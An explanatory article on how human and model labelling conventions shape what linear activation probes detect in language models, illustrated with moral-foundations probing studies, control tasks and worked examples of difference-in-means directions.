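# Who labels the data behind activation probes, and how labelling conventions shape what a probe reads as a value

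## How labels determine what a probe detects

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Researchers have trained probes for grammatical properties such as part of speech, for whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and for values such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They usually start with examples that people have labelled as having the property or lacking it, then train the probe to match those labels. Labellers seldom disagree much about parts of speech, but two people can agree on every fact about an insult and still disagree about whether it did any harm. A probe for harm therefore detects harm as its labellers understood the word, given the instructions they worked from.

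### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, usually thousands. Linear probing assumes that models encode concepts as directions in this space. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) identifies this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds for harm, the activations of harmful texts lie further along some direction than those of harmless texts.

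A linear probe is an attempt to find that line. It consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the activation h, and a constant b. The probe's score for a text is w·h + b, the weighted sum of the activation's entries plus b, and a score above zero counts as a detection. The unit vector along w is the probe direction. For two probes on the same layer of the same model, the cosine of their directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

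Two methods of finding w are common. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then searches for the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

over n training examples. The label is yᵢ. It equals 1 if the annotator, the person or model that assigns labels, marked example i as having the property, and 0 otherwise; a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer, would put a fraction there instead. During training each example pulls w by an amount proportional to (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ. Change the label from 1 to 0 and the same text pulls the other way.

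Difference in means needs no search. One averages the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, averages those of the negative examples to get μ₋, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here the label determines which of the two averages a text joins. Turning the direction into a classifier also requires a threshold. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) got the highest accuracy in *Probing the Probes* by placing it halfway between the scores of the two averages, at ½(μ₊·w + μ₋·w).

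For this second kind of probe, changing the label of a text with activation h from negative to positive shifts μ₊ by (h − μ₊)/(n₊ + 1) and μ₋ by (μ₋ − h)/(n₋ − 1), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts before the change. With a thousand texts in each group, one careless label barely affects the probe. But a consistent disagreement about how to label a whole class of texts has a larger effect, because the shifts all point in roughly the same direction and add up.

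Labels can also affect which probe researchers choose after training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used difference in means to train probes that separate test contexts from deployment contexts in an 80-layer model. With one probe per layer for each of six training datasets, there were 480 probes for this one concept. For each dataset, the researchers kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a further set of labelled examples. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The labels in that further set therefore helped determine which layer was used to represent the concept.

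A probe's good fit to its training examples is very weak evidence about what it detects. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, however the two labels are assigned. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 100 images per concept, logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts they tried. Researchers therefore judge probes on examples held back from training, though the same annotators have usually labelled those too.

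### The parts of a labelling convention

Both formulas require someone to have already assigned y. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, note that probing requires a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input a value of the concept. Writing one can take substantial human effort. The need for one also limits what probing can find, since researchers can only probe for concepts they thought of beforehand and defined precisely enough to build good data for. A team with no category for disrespect will not discover it with a probe, however clearly the model encodes it. Sharkey and colleagues add that even Contrast-Consistent Search, which replaces most of the labelling with a requirement that probabilities be logically consistent, depends on datasets with clear positive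 and negative cases.

A value's labelling function is rarely a one-line rule, so it is better described as a convention with five parts: the category scheme, the instructions, the choice of annotators, the choice of negative examples, and the rules for combining and discarding labels.

The category scheme determines which labels are possible. If "violation" is a single category, physical injury and public humiliation are both labelled 1, and no later step can separate them. The instructions tell annotators how to sort texts into the categories, and annotators use their own judgment for whatever the instructions leave out. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which describes a careful procedure for delineating concepts before probing for them in language models, acknowledges that students assigned the labels and that some of the examples were "quite subjective with respect to the label".

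Negative examples deserve more attention than they get, because a direction runs from one set of texts to another and the texts that lack the concept shape it as much as the texts that have it. One current way to choose negatives is to write contrast pairs. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) contains instructions for a language-model agent that builds probes on request, without human labels. The agent has to write 25 pairs of sentences, where the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word that carries the concept, and then take the difference in means. It also has to vary the grammar from pair to pair, so that the direction does not reflect one sentence pattern. For the example in the instructions, female against male, the changes are fairly obvious. For harm, whoever writes the pair must decide what the smallest change is that makes a harmful sentence harmless, and that decision depends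 on a view of what harm is. The agent is told to produce "a clean linear direction, not a culturally biased one", so it has to judge for itself which content is biased.

Finally, a labelling convention determines how to handle disagreement among annotators. Often the dataset's creators keep only the most common label, so a post on which annotators split two to one looks the same as one on which all three agreed. In other cases, an expert overrules the annotators, the annotators discuss contested items until they agree, or the creators drop those items.

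### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling instructions, which produce very different data. Under prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief, written down in guidelines, and keep their own opinions out of it. A social media company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Descriptive labelling asks annotators what they think, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of opinion. When annotators disagree in a prescriptive dataset, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive dataset, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure, although they cannot easily tell it from carelessness.

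Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect labels. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group (0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 on Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement).

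Members of the control group were asked a question about criteria and given a definition to apply, but they agreed with each other no more than people reporting their feelings did. The posts they disagreed about were not systematically different either, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. A dataset with a one-sentence definition may therefore be descriptive even if its instructions look prescriptive.

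The experiment was limited to annotators in the UK, recruited through one crowdsourcing site. The researchers deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement in the descriptive and control groups was probably lower than it would be for ordinary posts. The experiment did not involve a probe or any other classifier, but it is still indirectly relevant to probes, because annotators like these produce the labels y in the formulas above. A probe trained on the prescriptive group's labels has as its target a written policy that anyone can read and dispute, while one trained on the descriptive group's majority vote has as its target the unwritten, typical opinion of 20 people.

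Many existing datasets are neither clearly descriptive nor clearly prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse and judged three to be very close to the descriptive ideal and two very close to the prescriptive one. The other six leaned one way or the other or fitted neither. Even with good guidelines, the reason for a label can be lost, because annotators in prescriptive projects generally do not record which guideline led them to it, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. If a policy forbids both injury and disrespect, the finished dataset marks each offending text with a 1 but does not show which clause it broke.

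### Four texts and two groups

A small invented example shows how a labelling convention affects what a probe detects. A model's activations have only two entries, the first for injury and the second for disrespect, and two groups of annotators label four texts. Group X labels a text a violation only if it involves injury. Group Y does so if it involves injury or disrespect.

| Text | Activation | Label from X | Label from Y | Score on X's direction | Score on Y's direction |
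|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Disrespect only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For group X, the positive texts average (1, ½) and the negative texts (0, ½), so difference in means gives the direction (1, 0). For group Y, the three positive texts average (⅔, ⅔) and the only negative text is at (0, 0), so the direction is (1, 1)/√2 after scaling to unit length. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With the midpoint thresholds, 0.5 for X and 0.47 for Y, each probe reproduces all of its own group's labels.

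Both teams could truthfully report 100% accuracy for a "violation probe" on the same model and the same four texts, yet their probes classify the text that contains only disrespect in opposite ways. Accuracy against a team's own labels doesn't reveal this, because it only measures how well the probe matches that team's labellers. X's probe would score 75% against Y's labels, because the two teams label that one text differently. A test set without such texts would show no difference between the probes.

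Other parts of the convention, such as which texts are collected, can change the probe's direction as much as the definition does. Suppose group X keeps its rule but happens to collect only texts with both wrongs and texts with neither. The direction becomes (1, 1)/√2, the same as Y's, even though every annotator considered only injury. If X instead contrasts injury-only texts with disrespect-only texts, the direction is (1, −1)/√2, and the probe treats disrespect as evidence against a violation.

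Discarding contested texts has a similar effect. If the two groups pool their labels and drop the one contested text as too ambiguous to use, the positive average is (1, ½) and the negative average is (0, 0). The dropped text then scores 0.45, just below the resulting probe's threshold of 0.56, so the probe's classifications match group X's labels on all four texts. Nobody chose X's labels over the other group's; the result comes from a rule that looks like ordinary data cleaning.

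Real activations are much messier than this, and researchers don't work with models that have one entry for injury and another for disrespect. But where a model encodes both features, the labels and the selection of texts still determine how the probe mixes them.

### Control tasks

Researchers have long worried about whether high accuracy reflects the model or the probe, and their best-known safeguard is the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags. For the control, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. The random tags correspond to nothing in grammar, so a probe can only score well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt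 and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and argued that a good probe should have a lot of it. Their linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer did a touch better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but also got 92.8% on the random ones, leaving 4.5 points. The second probe had so much capacity to memorise that its accuracy said little about ELMo.

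*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for always giving a word the same tag, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the task fairly trivial, unlike natural language, and best solved by pure memorisation. The method is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with probes that predict which intermediate states of a model's written reasoning will help it to answer directly. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position. To check this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama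 and 0.263 for Qwen.

These controls don't test the labels themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is reasonable if readers remember that the annotators defined that property. A control task's random labels don't depend on the annotators' views. If groups X and Y trained the same type of probe on the same large collection of texts, their control accuracies would be nearly equal, and two probes with equally high accuracy on their own groups' labels would be about equally selective. In *What are They Thinking?*, performance fell sharply when the researchers randomised the training data. This suggests that their probes did not simply learn the task on their own, but it doesn't address the subjectivity of the students' labels. Shuffling within groups, as in the reasoning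 study, can rule out a shortcut that researchers have thought of, such as the topic of a text, but it still takes the labels as given.

### High accuracy without the concept

The most direct evidence that accuracy can mislead comes from an image classifier, ResNet50, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed for 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then ran it on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe with these mistakes as its "positive" examples, so the training set for the second "horse" probe included no picture labelled as containing a horse.

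On held-out images, where guessing would score 50%, the standard probes averaged 81% and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%. The mean cosine between the two was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sink and toilet, different objects that share a setting. Some of the 0.62 is a result of the procedure, since the standard probes were used to select the training images for the misaligned ones. The accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it means that a probe can learn to detect horses fairly well from pictures of whatever tends to surround them, presumably grass and fences.

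A second test avoids that weakness. The researchers pasted random backgrounds behind the objects in the test images. Accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.55 for logistic regression and from 0.80 to 0.54 for difference in means, both close to guessing. Such composite pictures are unnatural and may disturb the network in other ways, so the drop perhaps overstates how much the probes rely on background. The probes had still learned something about the objects themselves, mixed with their usual surroundings. Moving activations along the dog direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an irrelevant concept.

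The problem is worse for values in one respect, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could check their probes against outlines of the object in each picture, and no such outline exists for disrespect. If texts about injury in a training set also tend to contain swearing, one can test for swearing separately, but annotators differ on whether swearing is part of the violation or only accompanies it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result only as a hypothesis, because probes find correlations and a model may not use the direction at all. They recommend following up with causal experiments and tests on data unlike the training set. These would help to show what the direction does in the model, but not which group's definition of a violation is the right one to test against.

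Earlier work on image models had shown that a probe's direction can depend heavily on the dataset used to train it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained two probes on a scene-recognition network for each of 32 concepts, one with images from the ADE20k dataset and one with images from Pascal. The probes worked well on both datasets, with a mean AUROC of 92 and 88 out of 100, but the two directions for each concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of about 0.08. The researchers suspected that differences between the image collections were the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

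The same study used a method that names each neuron after the labelled concept to which it responds most strongly. About half of 123 neurons received very different names when the dataset changed (60 by the count in the main text, 69 in the appendix). One was named a pool-table neuron using ADE20k and a horse neuron using Pascal. In milder cases, the names differed because the datasets used different categories, such as "plant" in one and "potted plant" in the other. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports something similar in newer models that combine images and text. Probes for an object's orientation, trained on two different sets of images, had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20.

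Little can be concluded from a low cosine between two probes alone. With many dimensions and few examples, many directions separate the data about equally well, so two probes trained on random halves of a single dataset might also diverge. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gap Ramaswamy and colleagues found comes from the choice of dataset. The gap also did not come from any deep dispute over what a dog or a ceiling is. This makes evidence about value probes hard to interpret, because two probes can have a low cosine when their annotators agree and high accuracy when the annotators disagree. The useful comparison is how both probes score the texts that two groups of annotators label differently. Finding those texts requires labels from both groups, and most datasets have only one set.

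## Moral foundations labelled by survey respondents, Reddit annotators and a language model

Moral psychology is one of the few fields in which separate groups have labelled texts with nearly the same set of values. The values come from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. Survey respondents have sorted short scenarios into the theory's categories, trained students have labelled thousands of Reddit comments with them, and a language model has written example sentences for each category. Two studies from 2026 turned such examples into probe directions. One compared the directions from two datasets for the same value and found cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.21.

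### Moral Foundations Theory

The theory holds that moral judgement draws on several sets of intuitions, or foundations, which evolved to deal with different problems of living together. It began with five foundations, and its developers later added a sixth, liberty. For each foundation, the table gives an act that violates it. The acts come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of test scenarios, as sampled in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*.

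| Foundation | Concern | Act that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Other people's suffering | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks |
| Fairness | Justice and cheating | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | The US ambassador jokes in Britain about stupid Americans |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | An employee undermines the boss's ideas in front of others |
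| Sanctity (or purity) | Contamination of body or spirit | A morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse |
| Liberty | Domination by others | A man forbids his wife any clothes he has not approved |

The theory also predicts that the foundations form two clusters. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they tie individuals into groups. Researchers can test whether a language model organises values in the same way. If it does, the directions for care and fairness should be closer to each other than either is to the direction for loyalty.

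Some psychologists reject separate moral foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts moral foundations theory with Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's Theory of Dyadic Morality, in which most moral judgements are based on perceived harm between people. On that view, someone who condemns the meal at the morgue has a victim in mind, perhaps the dead person's family. Surveys haven't settled the question. They often find several dimensions, as a theory of many foundations predicts, but the dimensions correlate, as they would if they all reflected a concern about harm.

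The theory's supporters have also revised it. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality, which concerns equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match effort or talent. The claim that hard workers deserve higher pay falls under fairness in the older scheme and under proportionality in the newer one, and it may conflict with equality. A fairness probe trained with the older labels can't distinguish equality from proportionality.

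The choice of scheme therefore determines which value labels a probe can have, before anyone collects an activation. A researcher who accepts dyadic morality might train one probe for harm, while one who follows Haidt would train six. Another theory derives seven moral domains from forms of human cooperation. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, tried to derive the categories from ordinary people's judgements. They told participants about something a person had done, asked how likely that person was to do various other things, and built a hierarchy of moral violations from the answers. They then tested this hierarchy against a model based on Moral Foundations Theory. Language-model researchers have mostly adopted the existing foundations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, describes its choice of Moral Foundations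 Theory as pragmatic, because six foundations are a manageable number and the predicted grouping is testable.

### Who labelled the Vignettes and the Reddit Corpus

In *Moral foundations vignettes*, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) wrote 132 short scenarios, each describing an act meant to violate one particular foundation. The psychologists assigned each label when they wrote the scenario. Survey respondents then checked the labels by saying which foundation each act violated, and an answer counted as "correct" if it matched the psychologists' label.

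The published data include, for each vignette, the share of respondents who chose the intended foundation. This share is close to a soft label, and a probe could be trained on it. The 2026 studies instead gave each vignette a single foundation. Reblitz-Richardson used the shares only to pick the five vignettes per foundation with the highest agreement, which kept the acts that divided respondents out of the probe data. The study describes the people surveyed only as "respondents", so readers cannot tell whose moral vocabulary the chosen vignettes fit best. Some vignettes clearly assume an American audience. For Polish participants, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* had to change the US ambassador in Britain to a Polish ambassador in Germany.

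Much more is known about the people who labelled the Reddit comments. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 English comments from 12 Reddit forums, covering US politics, French politics and everyday life. Moral language is rare even in these forums, so the researchers scored every candidate comment by its similarity to a list of moral words and took half of the sample from the top 5%. The theory's vocabulary therefore influenced which comments the annotators saw and which labels they could use.

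Twenty-seven undergraduate research assistants trained as annotators for two months, with lectures, readings, discussions and practice annotation. Early on, they talked through disagreements and sometimes changed labels. Trager and colleagues worried that too much of this would suppress real differences in moral judgement, so they asked annotators to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the instructions were partly prescriptive and partly descriptive.

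Five of the 27 then did the rest of the annotation. Trager and colleagues chose them for their commitment to the project and their agreement with other annotators. Selecting for agreement works against the aim of preserving differences, because a student with consistent but unusual moral views was less likely to be kept on. They also collected each annotator's age, gender, income, religion, politics and answers to a moral questionnaire, and found that the group leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average. Other researchers can request these records, which is unusual, and could use them to check, for example, whether the more conservative annotators used the loyalty label differently.

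At least three annotators labelled each comment using the six foundations of the 2023 revision, which include equality and proportionality instead of fairness and leave out liberty. Annotators could also choose "thin morality" for a moral judgement that doesn't clearly refer to any foundation. To summarise the labels, Trager and colleagues counted a foundation as present if at least half of a comment's annotators had marked it. About two in five comments had four annotators, so a tie on those counted as present. Trager and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ and, because loyalty, sanctity and proportionality seldom appeared, also with a version adjusted for rare labels.

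### Vignette directions tested on Reddit comments

Yu and colleagues combined the two sets of human labels. They built directions from vignettes, then checked whether Reddit comments labelled with a foundation scored higher along the matching direction. They tested 14 models, in seven pairs, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

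Yu and colleagues thought about 130 vignettes were too few, so they had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write more. This gave them 1,325 vignettes, about nine-tenths of them written by the model. The vignettes are divided among five foundations and a control category, "social norms", for behaviour that breaks a convention without being immoral. In the prompt they print, which is for emotional harm, they ask for single sentences in the style of the originals, which often begin "You see". They rule out physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflict between groups, and tell the model to write about strangers or people who barely know each other.

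These restrictions produce clean examples, but they also build the separation between foundations into the texts. In real life, when a manager humiliates an employee, the act violates care and also involves authority. The prompt excludes such cases from the care set, which makes care and authority easier to tell apart.

Human experts reviewed the new vignettes for clarity and correct labels. In a further survey, 39 people, mostly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated the wrongness of the acts in the new and original vignettes on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.31 for the new vignettes and 3.45 for the originals, and a statistical test showed the two were equivalent within a margin set in advance. This supports the claim that the new vignettes are about as serious as the originals. The participants were not asked which foundation each act violated, so the evidence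 for the labels is the experts' review.

Yu and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each vignette and computed a direction as a difference in means, with either the other foundations or the social-norm vignettes as negatives. They used the Reddit labels only for validation, and kept only comments with a single label and a high-confidence annotation. For each model and foundation, they measured the gap between the scores of labelled comments and comparison comments, in units of the within-group standard deviation, and reported the layer where the gap was largest.

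In the seven base models, the gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest average gap, 0.59. Authority was generally the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations correspond to "highly separable linear axes", which seems too strong for the Reddit results. The median AUROC across the base models was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, where 0.5 is chance. A comment labelled loyalty thus outscored a comparison comment about 56 times in 100, even at a layer selected using the same comments. However, the comments are messy, and the directions came from neat one-sentence vignettes. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation scored above chance, which is some evidence that the vignettes and the students' labels have something in common.

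Labelled comments scored lower than comparison comments, reversing the relationship, at a third of the layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and at 4% in the instruction-following version. Further training widened the gap between the two sets of comments by 0.35 for care in that model, but narrowed it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The labels stayed the same throughout, so a direction that works in one version of a model may need checking again in the next.

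The Reddit labels also don't exactly match the vignette categories. The students didn't label fairness, so a test of the fairness direction has to combine equality and proportionality. Yu and colleagues explain how they did this for a questionnaire, but not for the comments. The corpus has no label for social norms either. In different places, Yu and colleagues describe the comparison comments as "Social Norm" posts, non-moral posts and posts without the label in question.

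A discrepancy in the size of the corpus may matter more. Yu and colleagues report 61,200 posts, but Trager and colleagues collected 16,123 comments. The larger figure is close to the number of individual annotations, which add up to about 61,100 in the corpus's own table. If Yu and colleagues treated each annotation as a separate post, one annotator's confident opinion was enough to put a comment in the validation set, and the same comment could appear under two foundations.

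The models did not show the predicted two-group pattern. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Sanctity was separate from all the other foundations in 12 models too, though not the same 12. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.27. In the instruction-following Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between them was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for compliance and so draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. They also point out that the two-group pattern does not hold consistently across human cultures.

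Another possible explanation is that the students found loyalty and authority hard to tell apart in political comments. Similar comments would then end up under both labels, and the gap would be small in any model. The foundations are also spread unevenly across the forums, so some of the larger gaps may reflect topics, such as relationships or elections. Comparing comments within a single forum would help check this.

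Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as support for moral foundations theory over dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn acts for the harm they perceive in them. But the directions are compatible with dyadic morality too, because a model could represent treason and defilement differently as subjects even if people condemn both for perceived harm. The vignettes were also written to keep the foundations apart, and the validation set excluded comments with more than one label.

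The directions affect what the models produce. When Yu and colleagues added them to the activations, answers to the theory's own questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Because that questionnaire uses the theory's categories, they also moved activations from authority towards care and gave the models a questionnaire from a different theory of values. The answers changed as predicted in 76% of 84 cases, compared with about half expected by chance.

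### Sentence pairs written by Claude

Reblitz-Richardson used no human annotators for the main dataset. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,200 candidate pairs from hand-written seed examples. Each pair contained a sentence meant to express one of six moral foundations, including liberty, and a neutral sentence that matched it in length, structure and topic. Automatic filters compared the sentences' length and similarity, searched for keywords and removed duplicates. A language model then judged the quality of the neutral sentences. The final set had 240 pairs, 40 for each foundation.

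Claude wrote each sentence to fit a given foundation, so the label again came before the text. Nobody checked the sentences as survey respondents had checked the original vignettes, so the care direction depends on the seeds, how Claude interpreted care and how another model interpreted neutrality.

The probes were linear classifiers, similar to logistic regression, trained on three models from the Allen Institute for AI: OLMo-2 in sizes of about 1 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 32 pairs per foundation for training and 8 for testing, every probe for the smaller OLMo-2 reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. A perfect result on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, and picking the best of 16 layers also inflates the measured accuracy. The study therefore treats the accuracy as a sign that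 the foundations are easy to decode and bases its argument on the angles between the directions.

At layer 7 of the smaller model, the cosines between the directions for different foundations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern "integration", meaning that the foundations have separate directions that share a common element.

These cosines also allow a test of the predicted grouping. The cosine averages 0.265 over the six pairs within a group, such as care and fairness or loyalty and authority, and 0.260 over the nine pairs that cross between the groups. To judge whether this tiny difference of 0.005 could be chance, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. Only ten divisions are possible, so the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.10, above the usual 0.05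 limit for significance. In this model, the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, so the p-value was never below 0.40. The study rightly describes this as an absence of evidence, since the test might also miss a small effect.

Both 2026 studies found that loyalty and authority are close, and neither found the predicted grouping. Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated, while Reblitz-Richardson found it in a cluster with care at 10 of 16 layers. The studies used different models, labels and negative examples, any of which could explain the difference.

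Another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests suggests that the categories depend heavily on the labels. Clustering algorithms grouped the larger OLMo-2's activations for the moral sentences without being given the foundations. The resulting clusters barely matched the foundations. The agreement score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, peaked at 0.032. The model's activations contain enough information to tell the foundations apart once someone supplies the labels, but this isn't the main way the sentences differ.

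The probes also depended on the style of Claude's sentences. On short stories about moral dilemmas, which Claude also wrote, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than guessing. Their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs, but all the scores shifted between plain statements and stories, so the threshold separated moral from neutral text poorly. Someone applying such a probe to a new kind of text may find that it flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

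### How negative examples change the directions

Positive cosines between foundations can also come from the choice of negatives. Suppose that concepts A and B use the same negative texts, and write a, b and n for the average activations of the A texts, the B texts and the negatives. The two difference-in-means directions lie along a − n and b − n, so their cosine is

cos = (a − n)·(b − n) / (|a − n| |b − n|)

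Suppose a, b and n are equally long and the dot product of any two is 0. The numerator is then |n|² and each length in the denominator is √2 |n|, so the cosine is ½. Two unrelated concepts therefore look fairly similar because both directions start from the same point, n.

Reblitz-Richardson produced almost exactly this effect. The study trained probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine was 0.013. When all six shared a pool of 40 neutral sentences, it was 0.53. The moral probes had their own matched sentences and still averaged 0.26, about twenty times the figure for the matched non-moral concepts. This is the study's best evidence that the foundations have something in common in the model. What they have in common may not be morality itself, because moral sentences tend to be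 emotional and the study didn't run a comparison with matched emotional sentences that have no moral content.

Using the other foundations as negatives, as Yu and colleagues did for some of their directions, has the opposite effect. Take K foundations with equally many texts, let μₖ be the average activation for foundation k, and let μ̄ be the average over all of them. The direction for foundation k is then

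wₖ = μₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₖ μⱼ = (K/(K − 1)) (μₖ − μ̄)

The differences from an overall average always sum to zero, so these directions must on average point away from one another. If all K directions are equally long, the mean cosine between pairs is −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five foundations. This holds for any model and any texts, so whether care and loyalty seem similar or opposed can depend on what a researcher subtracts.

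The choice of comparison text also changes what the score means. A care direction built against neutral sentences gives a high score to text that expresses care as a moral concern. One built against the other foundations gives a high score to text that has more to do with care than with, say, fairness, so a comment that appeals strongly to both may score in the middle. The social-norm vignettes raise a different problem, because they require a line between immoral acts and merely unconventional ones. Trager and colleagues define authority to include respect for tradition, so someone who takes that foundation seriously might regard some of the unconventional acts as wrong and count them as positive examples rather than negatives.

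Reblitz-Richardson found that neutral sentences with accidental moral content raised the average cosine, though the broad conclusions stayed the same. The reason isn't obvious. Subtracting slightly moral sentences should remove some of what the foundations have in common and so lower the cosine, which suggests that these sentences also shared other features. The study describes the range from 0.22 to 0.27 as a lower bound on the true similarity, but if flawed neutral sentences raise the cosine, any that got past the filters would have made these figures too high.

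### The same foundation from two datasets

Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether the directions depended on the dataset. The test used the five original vignettes with the highest agreement for each foundation, 30 in total, to compute difference-in-means directions in the larger OLMo-2. Directions for Claude's sentences were computed the same way, so that the method would not account for any difference. The table below compares the two directions for each foundation at layer 12. The last column is the squared cosine, which is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other.

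| Foundation | Cosine between the two directions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Sanctity | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Care | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Loyalty | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Fairness | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Authority | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Reblitz-Richardson considers this a successful replication. The directions are positively aligned for all six foundations, even though the two sets of texts have different authors and went through different checks. Reblitz-Richardson takes the fact that they agree at all as evidence that the directions reflect the model's own representations rather than quirks of one dataset.

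A comparison with chance partly supports this reading. Activations in this model have 4,096 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The cosine for authority is more than four times as large, and the one for liberty is about thirteen times as large. According to the study's text, all six cosines are positive, but the printed values are absolute, so they can't confirm the signs. If all six are positive, that would be unlikely for unrelated directions.

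The other interpretation is that the two datasets produced largely different directions under the same names. Cosines of 0.21 and 0.07 correspond to angles of 78 and 86 degrees, and unrelated directions would be at 90 degrees. The two "authority probes" have half a percent in common, as measured by squared cosine.

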